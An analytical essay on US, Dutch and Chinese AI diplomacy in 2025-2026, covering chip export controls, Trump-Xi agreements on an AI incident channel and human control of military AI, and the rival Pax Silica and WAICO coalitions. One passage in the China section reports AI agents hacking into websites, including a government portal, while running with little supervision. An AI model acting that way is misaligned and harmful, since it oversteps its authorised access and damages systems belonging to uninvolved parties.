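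The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, explained his government's position on 12 May in answers to questions from Hoogeveen, a member of parliament (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, 2026, *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*). He said his government shared its partners' concern about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology but objected to the American bill applying outside the United States, because "each country is responsible for its own export control legislation". He described Dutch policy as "surgical", with officials judging each licence application on its merits and not singling out countries. This approach is very different from a presumption of denial for China.

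Sjoerdsma also objected that broad measures could reduce Dutch companies' revenue and market share and make trade less predictable. ASML had a great deal to lose. China accounted for 33 per cent of its revenue in 2025, according to Hoogeveen's question, and that share was expected to fall to about 20 per cent in 2026. CSIS gives 27 per cent for 2025. The Dutch prime minister and two of his colleagues made the same points as Sjoerdsma when they accompanied the king and queen to the United States that spring.

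In a second set of answers on 15 June, three days after the ban on Anthropic's models, Sjoerdsma (2026) wrote that the bill went against the principle that the Netherlands shapes its own export policy. He did not mention American claims of dominance in either set, though one of the June questions was about what the bill meant for Dutch and European "policy autonomy". If he thought American rhetoric made the request harder to accept, he could have said so in that answer with little risk.

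He took the argument to Washington the following week, where he met Lutnick and members of Congress. He told reporters that it would be "undesirable from our point of view" if the excellent cooperation between the two governments became "cooperation by force". Sterling and Alper, in *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*, also reported that he signed the declaration making his country a member of Pax Silica during the trip. Against the background of the White House's rhetoric, he had joined an American-led group by choice and argued against a bill that his country could not opt out of if it became law.

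The Dutch government still opposed the US MATCH Act in autumn 2026. On 18 November, IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reported that the government had formally rejected the bill, citing sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML. Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026) reported that the government had told Politico the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners.

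In 2023 the Dutch restricted ASML's sales after long talks, and American officials kept quiet about what they had asked for. The 2026 proposal would cost ASML more because it covers older machines and perhaps their maintenance. It is also public and has a deadline, so a Dutch minister who agreed to it could hardly present the decision as his own. CSIS thinks foreign governments may be warier of a mandate from Congress than of a negotiated arrangement, and that Japan and the Netherlands would need burdensome legislative work before they could join a small group with common controls on these machines. The pressure comes from both parties in Congress, so a president who used gentler language would face the same bill.

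## How China answered, and what it agreed to in 2026

Xi met Trump three times in 2026, and two of those meetings ended with some form of agreement on AI. Unlike the Dutch ministers who argued with Washington over chipmaking machines, China's leaders had no alliance with the United States to protect. If talk of dominance makes governments refuse limits, the refusal should therefore have been easiest to see in China.

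### What Chinese officials said in reply

The Chinese government answered the Action Plan mainly with a competing offer. On 26 July 2025, three days after the plan came out, Premier Li Qiang told the World AI Conference in Shanghai, without naming the United States, that AI risked becoming an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI, and his government published its own plan for governing the technology worldwide. Organisers had scheduled the conference long before, so Li probably did not write his speech in response to the American text. Xi repeated the proposal, which later became WAICO, at the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in South Korea that autumn (Business Recorder, 2025), after Trump had gone home.

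Xi was just as indirect a year later, when China hosted APEC in Shenzhen. On 18 November 2026 he told business leaders that "unilateralism and protectionism are rampant" and asked whether the region should "open doors or close doors" (Xinhua, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit*, 2026). George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group noted that Xi had not mentioned export controls, Nvidia or the United States. Chen said China wanted to look like a partner in technology, in contrast to a more restrictive Washington (Kurtenbach and Castillo, *China's Xi and other Asian leaders say Asia-Pacific must embrace open trade*, 2026).

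In these speeches Li and Xi were speaking largely to third countries, and they complained about exclusion, which is a matter of policy rather than rhetoric. Chinese officials had also accused Washington of seeking "hegemony" in October 2022, when Biden's officials were avoiding claims of dominance, so they seem to have been responding more to American controls than to American boasts. But this is weak evidence that the boasts did no harm, because a government that wants to appear calm and open has good reason to ignore an insult in public even if it resents it.

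Xi was more direct about rank when he spoke to Trump in person.

### Beijing in May

Trump's visit in mid-May was his first to China in nine years. In his opening remarks, Xi asked whether the two countries could overcome "the Thucydides Trap" and create "a new paradigm of major country relations", according to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Holds a Bilat with Xi Jinping of China in Beijing* (2026). "Thucydides Trap" is the political scientist Graham Allison's term for the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace an established one. By speaking of "major country relations", Xi put the two states in the same class.

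The two leaders discussed AI safety, including possible shared standards, but signed nothing. The US trade representative said that export controls on chips had not come up, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. By then Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, or roughly 750,000 in total. By July very few had been delivered, according to an American trade official, and in September Chinese customs officers were still holding them up.

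The Chinese government was turning away H200 chips that Washington had already agreed to sell, apparently because it wanted Chinese companies to buy from Chinese suppliers. Offering access to the H200 in return for limits on AI therefore gave Washington little leverage, whatever tone the Americans took.

Beijing did not favor a general slowdown either. Stan reports that when the AI industry itself proposed slowing development, Beijing dismissed the idea as fearmongering. Chinese officials may have distrusted the American companies behind the proposal, but they would have disliked restraint even without the White House's boasts.

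### Washington in September

The September agreement began in trade talks. On Sunday 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng met at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. They mainly discussed a trade truce due to expire on 10 November, according to *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). The Americans also wanted more Chinese rare earth magnets, which go into cars and chips. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a spokesman for China's commerce ministry later said the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI during this round of talks. He evidently did not count the earlier meeting in Geneva under Biden.

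Xi then made a three-day state visit to Washington, after which the two governments published separate statements. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. According to the American statement, the countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, would hold the next exchange "by November 2026", and would set up a communication channel for "SI incidents". According to the Chinese one, they had agreed to establish an "AI Dialogue", would hold the next exchange "in November 2026", and would set up a channel for "AI incidents".

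Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", Trump's name for AI. Even if they did, Chinese officials did not use the term at home. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses only "artificial intelligence".

Chinese officials accepted the content of an agreement but left out the American vocabulary, much as the Dutch and Japanese had done with their export controls in 2023. When each government writes its own statement, a leader can sign without repeating the other side's words to the public, so offensive or odd language is less of an obstacle. This method suits short, vague promises. A treaty with inspections would need a single agreed meaning, and negotiators would have to settle what counts as an "SI incident".

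So far nobody has publicly done that. Berkowitz pointed out that it was not clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Bessent described the channel's purpose in general terms on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

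OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out tasks online with little supervision, had hacked into websites including an Australian government portal, and other laboratories reported similar incidents. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese ministry's network in the same way, officials in Beijing might mistake it for an intelligence operation and retaliate. A prompt message from Washington could prevent that, if the company had told the American government, the government was willing to admit the breach, and someone in Beijing believed the message.

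Some people compared the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. But a hotline works only if somebody answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. In September 2026 the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). That memorandum may matter more than the AI channel.

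Trump's public comments suggest that the aim of staying ahead held back Washington as much as Beijing. He said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reported that Xi, by contrast, said the technology must develop under human control. Xi was not offering any particular restriction, however.

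### Shenzhen in November

Shortly before the third meeting, the Commerce Department introduced its rule against Chinese companies renting advanced chips abroad. An alleged espionage scandal at Nvidia had also strengthened the members of Congress who wanted tighter controls, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Xi nevertheless went ahead with the meeting on 19 November, and both governments later described it as a success.

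Earlier that day, Trump had told APEC leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Reports differ on what he said next. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI". Business Standard, carrying a Bloomberg report, and IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) have the same sentence with "robust" instead of "globalist".

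No transcript seems to be public, but "globalist" is the better guess. Trump often uses it as an insult, whereas "robust" is usually a compliment. It also matches what Kratsios said in New Delhi when he rejected global governance of AI. The Turkish state agency also has "globalist", in Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), as does Europa Press' *Trump rechaza cualquier "regulación globalista" sobre la IA* (2026). IANS took its quotations from the White House press pool, a few reporters who take notes for the rest. If Bloomberg did the same, the two reports of "robust" may both come from one person who misheard.

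The word makes some difference to what other governments could hope for. If Trump opposes "globalist" regulation, he might still accept a bargain with one other country, but if he opposes "robust" regulation, he would presumably dislike a strict bargain with anybody. Neither version offered the other leaders much, though. In the rest of the sentence, which is the same in every version, Trump rejected "anything to control and stifle" AI, and he added that "we won't allow that to happen".

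According to Anadolu, Trump also said in the speech that he was proud of America's position as "world leader" in AI. That phrase is milder than "unquestioned and unchallenged", but Xi, the summit's host, heard it a few hours before his own meeting with Trump.

### Two accounts of one conversation

Bessent gave the main American account of what Trump and Xi then agreed. Back from the trip, he told CNBC on 20 November that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". He counted this among the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

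The Chinese account is more general. In Xinhua's Russian-language report of the meeting, *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate more closely, prevent risks from AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. This was Xi's proposal, not an agreement between the leaders, and the sentence reporting it does not refer to weapons or armed forces.

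The two accounts are compatible. Xi may have stated a general principle that Bessent then applied to the military, or the leaders may have agreed on military AI and Chinese officials may have preferred to publicise the broader principle. But Xinhua's sentence on AI includes no new requirement for the Chinese military.

Even Bessent's version can be read in several ways. In a single interview he moved from "any military decisions" to "major military actions", and then to the launch of a "major military operation". A rule about every decision would cover a drone that picks its own target, but a rule about launching an operation would not if an officer had ordered the attack and left the later choices to software. "Involved" is also vague, since it could describe a person who approves each strike, one who watches a screen and can stop the attack, or one who signed an order the day before.

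Neither side could easily check whether the other was honoring the understanding. Inspectors in the 1920s could count battleships, but outsiders cannot see whether a human approved a launch, and an army can change its software settings in minutes. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), written nine days after the meeting, reported that neither government had yet explained how the understanding would work.

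It is also unclear whether the AI dialogue held the session that both governments had planned for November. Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but the presidents can do that by talking to each other without the officials who know how to test a model ever meeting. Those officials would have to do most of the work if the two countries wanted to compare testing methods.

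### Compared with 2024

Biden's officials got one round of talks with China in Geneva and a one-sentence statement in Lima about nuclear weapons, while Trump's officials got at least one round of talks, an incident channel and the understanding on military action.

| | Lima, November 2024 | Washington, September 2026 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Accidents and other incidents involving AI | Major military actions |
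| American account | Humans keep control of the decision | A channel for "SI incidents" and a dialogue | Humans "always" involved |
| Chinese account | The same commitment on nuclear weapons | A channel for "AI incidents" and a dialogue | AI should always remain under human control |
| Where the terms appear | Separate statements by each government | Separate statements by each government | Bessent's interview and Xinhua's report |
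| Inspections or penalties | None | None announced | None announced |

China agreed on more topics with an administration that proclaimed dominance than with one that mostly avoided the word. This counts against the strongest form of the claim, that a rival will reject anything proposed by a power that says it will stay dominant. If Bessent's account is accurate, the Shenzhen understanding also covers far more military activity than the Lima sentence.

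The Lima commitment was firmer, however, because both governments published the same promise about a specific decision, whereas the military part of the Shenzhen understanding comes from the American account. Both sides put the September terms in writing, but in press statements rather than a treaty, so neither country would break the law by not answering a call. None of the 2026 results is legally binding or obliges either country to stop a known project or open a laboratory to visitors.

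AI agents were also far less capable in 2024 than in 2026, and the case for an incident channel was harder to make. Any president who met Xi in the autumn of 2026 might have obtained some of what Trump did.

### Why China agreed

Fear of accidents explains well what the agreements cover. The incident channel, the planned exchange on testing and the rule about human involvement all deal with systems that might do something nobody intended. The September announcement came after well-known people in technology and politics had spent weeks calling for stricter rules. Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks, although his remedy was for American laboratories to stay ahead. The explanation fits Trump less well, because he had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI might threaten humanity. Fear probably influenced his officials more than it influenced him.

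Trade explains more of the timing. The AI talks in New York were part of the economic negotiations, and both governments wanted the truce to survive. In September the leaders extended it by two months. They also agreed to ease tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and China promised to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028. An AI channel was easy to add to a deal that also included coal and two pandas, and it gave both leaders something serious to announce.

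There is little sign that China gave way on AI in return for something on trade. Chip controls were not on the agenda in May. In November Washington tightened access to computing power just before the meeting, and Bessent still secured the military understanding. Beijing had done much the same at Bletchley in 2023. Chinese officials seem able to keep talks on AI risk separate from the dispute over chips, at least while the talks require little of them.

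Respect is the explanation most relevant to rhetoric. The Associated Press described Trump as "remarkably warm" to Xi in Washington. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two held hands and briefly hugged in Shenzhen, and that Trump spoke of a "very special relationship". Two of the year's four planned meetings were in China and two in the United States.

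American officials also chose words that suited Beijing. The White House titled its September fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Bessent spoke in November of "balance and reciprocity". A week later Xi described the relationship as one based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). After the trip, Bessent said that the United States did not want to decouple from China and "just" needed to "de-risk", terms Sullivan had used in 2023.

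This makes the three summits a poor test of how China responds to dominance language. The administration was still telling Americans and allies that the United States would dominate AI, but it spoke to Xi as one great power to another. Anyone who thinks status matters can argue that China accepted these agreements because Trump gave Xi the equal treatment he had asked Biden for in Lima. A proper test of that view would have required the Americans to present the incident channel as a tool of American supremacy, which they wisely did not do.

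Respect alone cannot have been enough, though. Xi received Trump at the Great Hall of the People in May, with plenty of ceremony on both sides, but no AI agreement followed. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the leaders' personal diplomacy was important. He also saw the new working-level contacts as an attempt to make the relationship more durable. That would be sensible, since Chinese planners cannot rely on a president's goodwill for long.

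The best explanation for the agreement is that both sides gave up so little. The Chinese government already said that AI should stay under human control. It had accepted weak texts at Bletchley and Lima but declined to sign the more demanding one at Seoul, and the published terms of 2026 go no further than the Seoul text. The United States, too, could accept a telephone line and a general principle while still trying to win. Bessent himself argued that the military understanding had nothing to do with the competition.

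The three meetings therefore show that American talk of dominance, at home and in allied capitals, does not stop Beijing from accepting modest agreements. They cannot show how Beijing would respond to a burdensome limit, such as data-centre inspections or a ceiling on training, because Washington did not publicly offer one. Trump's speech to the APEC leaders suggests he would have opposed such a limit.

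Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The tariff cuts and the future of the truce will probably take up most of their time. If they return to AI, their most useful step would be to agree on which incidents each side must report and how quickly. Though small, this would be their first AI agreement under which a violation by either government could be detected.

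## How countries responded when asked to choose a camp

While Trump and Xi were preparing for their meetings in 2026, their diplomats were recruiting other countries into rival groupings on AI. Pax Silica, the American one, is a non-binding coalition on supply chains for AI, chips and critical minerals. China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a treaty body with its headquarters in Shanghai. By the middle of August, about 60 governments had joined at least one of them. Only Kazakhstan was known to have joined both, though American officials wrote in a leaked draft letter that no country could belong to both.

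### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica at a summit in Washington on 12 December 2025. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its founding declaration, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from ITIF, a Washington technology think tank. "Silica" refers to the raw material of silicon chips. "Pax" is Latin for peace, but it also recalls the Pax Romana, the peace that Rome imposed on the peoples it ruled.

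The language at the launch was much less imperial. The State Department called the coalition a "positive-sum partnership" that was "not about isolating others", as quoted in The Tribune's *US forms Pax Silica with allies*. Sullivan had also called Biden's strategy "positive-sum" fourteen months earlier.

Signatories agree to strengthen the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chip factories and data centres, and to coordinate their policies on economic security. They hope to depend less on vulnerable suppliers and to produce more in countries they trust. In return, members get access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*. The United States also wants to move partners towards export controls, according to a Reuters report carried in The Jerusalem Post, *US to warn partners they cannot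 join AI coalition*. However, members can still sell chipmaking machines to China without breaking any rule.

Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined Pax Silica in January 2026, India in February and Sweden in March, according to the *Pax Silica* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. About a year earlier, the diffusion rule had put five of the first eleven members (Israel, Singapore, Qatar, the Emirates and India) in its second tier. For these five, joining a select group led by Washington was a visible promotion and a possible route to chips and investment. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), parts of the Indian press took Pax Silica for a club of chip producers that could enforce chokepoints, though the State Department had always presented it as mainly about AI.

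The largest group of new members came in the last full week of June. At a summit in Washington, Helberg announced that the European Commission, the Netherlands, Germany and Greece had joined, and that Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama would sign within days, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). The Netherlands had been a "non-signing partner" since December. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) put the membership at 24. Helberg also announced a scheme called Pax Pass for members that ship valuable AI components through Panama.

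The Europeans joined while foreigners were still barred from Anthropic's newest models. Several of their leaders had spent the previous ten days complaining about how Washington used its leadership, so the appeal of American leadership alone probably does not explain their decision. A government that has just lost access to something important may want to join the supplier's group because it no longer trusts the supplier.

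### The AI Opportunity Statement

In the same week, the State Department published a second text and the names of the countries that had signed it, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The text, called the "AI Opportunity Statement", had 35 signatories, including members of Pax Silica and other countries that wanted to align themselves with Washington on AI.

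Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has posted the short text as *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. Its signatories share three priorities: regulation that favours innovation, cooperation on supply chains and research, and a larger role for private companies. They commit to very little, using verbs such as "support", "aim", "plan", "seek" and "endeavor", and saying they will "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack".

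If anything, this is a weak promise to limit regulation, not AI. MLex described it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict rules, but a government with a strict AI law could probably sign it and argue that the law encourages investment by making AI more trustworthy. The text does not contain the words "safety" or "risk".

The words "dominance" and "United States" do not appear in the text that the 35 governments signed. The stack for export is "ours", meaning the signatories', whereas Trump's order of July 2025 was about the American stack. American diplomats did not rely on talk of dominance when they needed foreign signatures. The governments joined a "trusted partnership" among apparent equals, which is closer to how Biden's officials talked, and did not endorse American dominance or even American leadership.

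### WAICO and Xi's symphony

On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish WAICO, which Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier. The founders included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended and that Indonesia, Pakistan and Laos sent senior ministers to sign.

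At the accompanying conference, Xi said that no single country should monopolise AI. Without naming the United States, he called AI's development "a symphony of international cooperation" and not "a solo performance by a single country", as quoted by Stanciuc (2026) in *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. A week later, the Chinese government published a position paper for a UN meeting in New York, saying that countries should respect one another's "digital sovereignty" and choose their own technological paths.

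Chinese officials have described WAICO's aims in more detail than its members' duties. The independent intergovernmental organisation is meant to promote cooperation and global governance, and to keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Its main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make different systems work together and support open-source software, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a note from the RCC, an association of post-Soviet communications authorities. In these accounts, members do not have to restrict any AI system, admit inspectors or refuse American technology.

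Common standards could still matter a great deal. If 38 countries write their technical requirements around systems that Chinese companies already sell, those companies will win contracts there more easily. The White House hopes American standards will give American companies the same advantage.

China also wants to lead in AI. In 2017 its government set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It proposed WAICO, hosts it and was the first to ratify its founding agreement. According to Reuters, Xi has also promoted Chinese open-weight models as a challenge to American influence. Reuters reported in August, however, that Beijing was considering restricting foreign access to some of China's leading models. If it imposed those restrictions, a country that had joined WAICO to escape the risk of an American cut-off might face a Chinese one. Xi promises members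 equality, but a government deciding whether to believe him has to look at his policies, as it does with Washington's.

### A letter about loyalty

On 14 August 2026 Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement to "choose deliberately". "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," officials wrote. They called signing the Pax Silica Declaration "a commitment" and said membership could not be combined with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft did not mention China or WAICO by name.

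An American official explained the reason more openly, saying it was hard to see how countries could be "trusted partners in one technology ecosystem" while joining a Chinese initiative meant to advance "a competing vision for AI" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*). Reuters reported that another purpose was to deny China resources in the race to build the most advanced AI.

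The commitment comes from the Pax Silica Declaration, which had 25 signatories in August, so the draft would have warned at least ten of its 35 recipients about a declaration they had never signed. They had agreed only to the looser statement, which does not mention other groupings. The draft is also hard to reconcile with the State Department's assurance in December that Pax Silica was "not about isolating others".

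Reuters could not establish when the State Department planned to send the letter, or whether officials might change it first. The department refused to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". No later report seems to confirm that the letter went out, and no recipient seems to have answered it in public. The Chinese embassy in Washington responded to the story, saying that politicising trade and technology would "serve no one's interests".

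The threat in the letter was exclusion, and its force depended on how valuable membership was to each government. Exclusion could be serious for a government hoping for a large American-financed project, but it would be a minor embarrassment for one that had signed mainly to be seen taking part.

### Kazakhstan's two signatures

Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica Declaration in June and the WAICO agreement in July. Zhaslan Madiyev, a deputy prime minister who is also the minister for AI, signed the second agreement in Shanghai, so the decision was almost certainly deliberate.

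Kazakhstan's decision to join Pax Silica fit its usual foreign policy. The country borders Russia and China, and since independence in 1991 its leaders have pursued what they call a "multi-vector" policy, trying to stay on good terms with both and with the West. When Kazakhstan joined, Washington had not publicly told members to stay out of other groupings, and WAICO was still only a proposal.

Kazakhstan also has reserves of critical minerals that both sides want. The State Department celebrated it as the first Central Asian member of Pax Silica because of those reserves. If Washington expelled Kazakhstan for joining WAICO, it would lose one of the alternatives to Chinese supply that it had created Pax Silica to find. Kazakh officials may have concluded that they could safely ignore a warning that a country without minerals would have to take more seriously.

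The Kazakh embassy in Washington did not reply to a Reuters request for comment. Kazakhstan does not seem to have announced a withdrawal from either group since.

Kazakhstan has signed the agreement but may be able to avoid openly choosing a camp by never ratifying it. A treaty usually needs ratification at home before it binds a country, and China was the first to ratify this one, on 6 November, according to Xinhua. Without ratifying, Kazakhstan could tell Washington that it was not a full member and tell Beijing that its parliament had not had time to act. Its decision on ratification will be better evidence of its choice than either signing ceremony.

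### Whether the warning changed anyone's choice

The dates are fairly unhelpful to anyone who wants to credit or blame the letter.

| Date | Pax Silica and related texts | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7 signatories | A Chinese proposal |
| Late June 2026 | 24 members; 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement | A Chinese proposal |
| 16 July | No known change | 29 signatories |
| 30–31 July | No known change | 8 more sign |
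| 13–19 August | 25 signatories; Reuters reports the draft letter on 14 August | 38 signatories |
| 9 November | No later count known | 38 "founding members" |
| 16 November | News of the San Francisco Declaration, signed by ten members | No known change |

WAICO gained nine members in its first month. Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania signed on 31 July, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). These eight signed two weeks before anyone outside the American government is likely to have known about the letter, so they were probably not defying it, although some coverage presented WAICO's growth as happening in the face of American pressure.

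The number then appears to stop growing. On 9 November Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, still spoke of 38 founding members and said that more countries were welcome, Xinhua reported. The American warning may have deterred some countries, or the figure may simply leave out those that joined after the founding period. New organisations also tend to sign up their keenest members first, so growth may have slowed without the warning.

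There are no reports of any country leaving one group for the other, or of any of the 35 addressees following Kazakhstan into WAICO. Most had shown no sign of wanting to join. Japan, which was facing Chinese export controls, and Australia, a military ally of the United States, would have stayed out of the Shanghai-based organisation even without a letter.

Several WAICO members were not really choosing between camps. The diffusion rule had placed Russia, Belarus, Cuba, Venezuela, Iran and Sudan in its third tier, so they had few American chips to lose by joining. The choices of Brazil, Indonesia, Vietnam and Serbia are more informative, because these countries could plausibly have joined either group but joined only China's. There is no detailed record of their reasons. They may have resented American dominance, wanted cheap models and training, or seen no disadvantage in accepting a Chinese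 invitation.

Only one of Washington's own partners accepted the offer to join WAICO, which promised equality, carried no known obligations and was open to all of them. If resentment of American claims to superiority were very strong, more of them should have joined. But the others may have stayed out to protect their supply of chips, so their absence does not show that they were content with their rank.

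### A smaller group and a more serious subject

In November ten members of Pax Silica went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration, which is meant to help stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology. The photograph in Combs (2026), *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, shows officials from the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the Emirates and Britain. The signatories agreed to treat protecting critical technology supply chains as a "shared endeavour", according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

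The commitment to stop unauthorised transfers is the closest Pax Silica has come to a coordinated limit. Stopping these transfers means refusing some sales and monitoring some customers, which governments can do much better together. So far the signatories have agreed only to set up five working groups, with no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The costly decisions will come later, if the working groups propose common controls.

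All seven founders of Pax Silica signed, along with three countries that joined in the first two months of 2026. Neither the European Commission nor any EU country did, though Sweden, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands had joined the coalition by then. This is a large gap because the Netherlands is home to ASML, and reports emerged two days later that its government had formally rejected the MATCH Act. The Europeans may have had procedural reasons for not signing, since most had been members for less than five months, and they may sign later. Still, about 24 governments had joined a coalition that required almost nothing of them, and only ten signed when the subject moved closer to export controls.

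The ten signatories agreed to a text about a shared endeavour, and nobody asked them to help secure American dominance. Their signatures are evidence that the White House's language elsewhere did not deter them, but not that it helped.

### What members got for joining

Siding with the United States evidently did not guarantee access to advanced chips either. The Commerce Department's November licence requirement for these chips covers Brazil and Indonesia, both founders of WAICO, but also Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica that was signing the San Francisco Declaration at about the same time.

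If Pax Silica's founders face the same licensing as WAICO's, a country that has joined neither group has less reason to give up a Chinese offer for an American one. Washington could make the choice easier by giving Pax Silica members a reliable advantage, such as exemption from certain licences after an agreed security check. That would reward alignment, as Biden's officials did with G42.

Many governments accept offers from both sides without joining both organisations. Brazil and Indonesia belong to WAICO and are among the likely markets for the American AI Exports Program. The United States sells chips to China and holds a dialogue with Beijing on AI, which makes it awkward for American officials to tell Kazakhstan that signing an agreement in Shanghai is disloyal.

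Joining a camp is therefore weak evidence that a government is willing to accept limits. A country might sign the AI Opportunity Statement to attract investment and join WAICO to get technical training, without intending to restrain its own AI companies or exporters in either case. The membership lists mostly show which offers each country could accept without giving up much.

### Votes and signatures on common rules

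The record is different where governments had the chance to support rules or institutions open to everybody. Here Washington was often the one refusing.

At the Paris summit in February 2025, where Vance told delegates he had not come to talk about safety, about 60 countries and organisations signed a statement calling for "inclusive and sustainable" AI, including China, India, Japan, Canada, France, Germany and the European Union. The United States and Britain declined. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security, so its refusal was not simply an act of solidarity with Trump. The other allies signed three weeks after Trump had made dominance official policy, but the text was French, and we cannot infer from their signatures how they would have treated an American one.

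On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and an annual dialogue among governments on how to govern it. The panel is meant to summarise the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, but it has no power to forbid anything.

Less than a month later, on 24 September, Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". This went much further than the Action Plan's complaints about international bodies. A panel of scientists writing reports is very different from centralised control, though American officials may have feared that one would lead to the other.

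The disagreement came to a vote in the General Assembly on 12 February 2026. Members approved the secretary-general's list of 40 experts for the panel by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. America's European and Asian allies voted in favour, as did China and Russia. The American delegation argued that the panel exceeded the UN's mandate.

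This vote is the most lopsided result in the record, but it reflects a change in American policy more than a global verdict on American dominance. In March 2024 the General Assembly had adopted the American resolution on AI by consensus, so most governments already favoured UN work on the subject. They kept roughly that position after Biden left office, while Washington abandoned its own.

The vote counts against the idea that open dominance attracts followers. Pax Silica had at least nine members by then, several of them heavily dependent on American protection and chips, yet the United States gained only one vote. However, supporting the panel carried little risk. As far as is known, no country stood to lose chip shipments over it, and governments tend to vote more independently when the consequences are small.

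Later that month, the United States signed a non-binding declaration at the New Delhi summit alongside the European Union, Britain, China, Russia and Iran, MeriTalk reported. The declaration had 88 signatories, including international organisations, compared with 29 at Bletchley. In Paris, the United States had rejected a text that most of the same governments accepted. Trump's officials had not softened their language since then, as Kratsios's speech in New Delhi showed.

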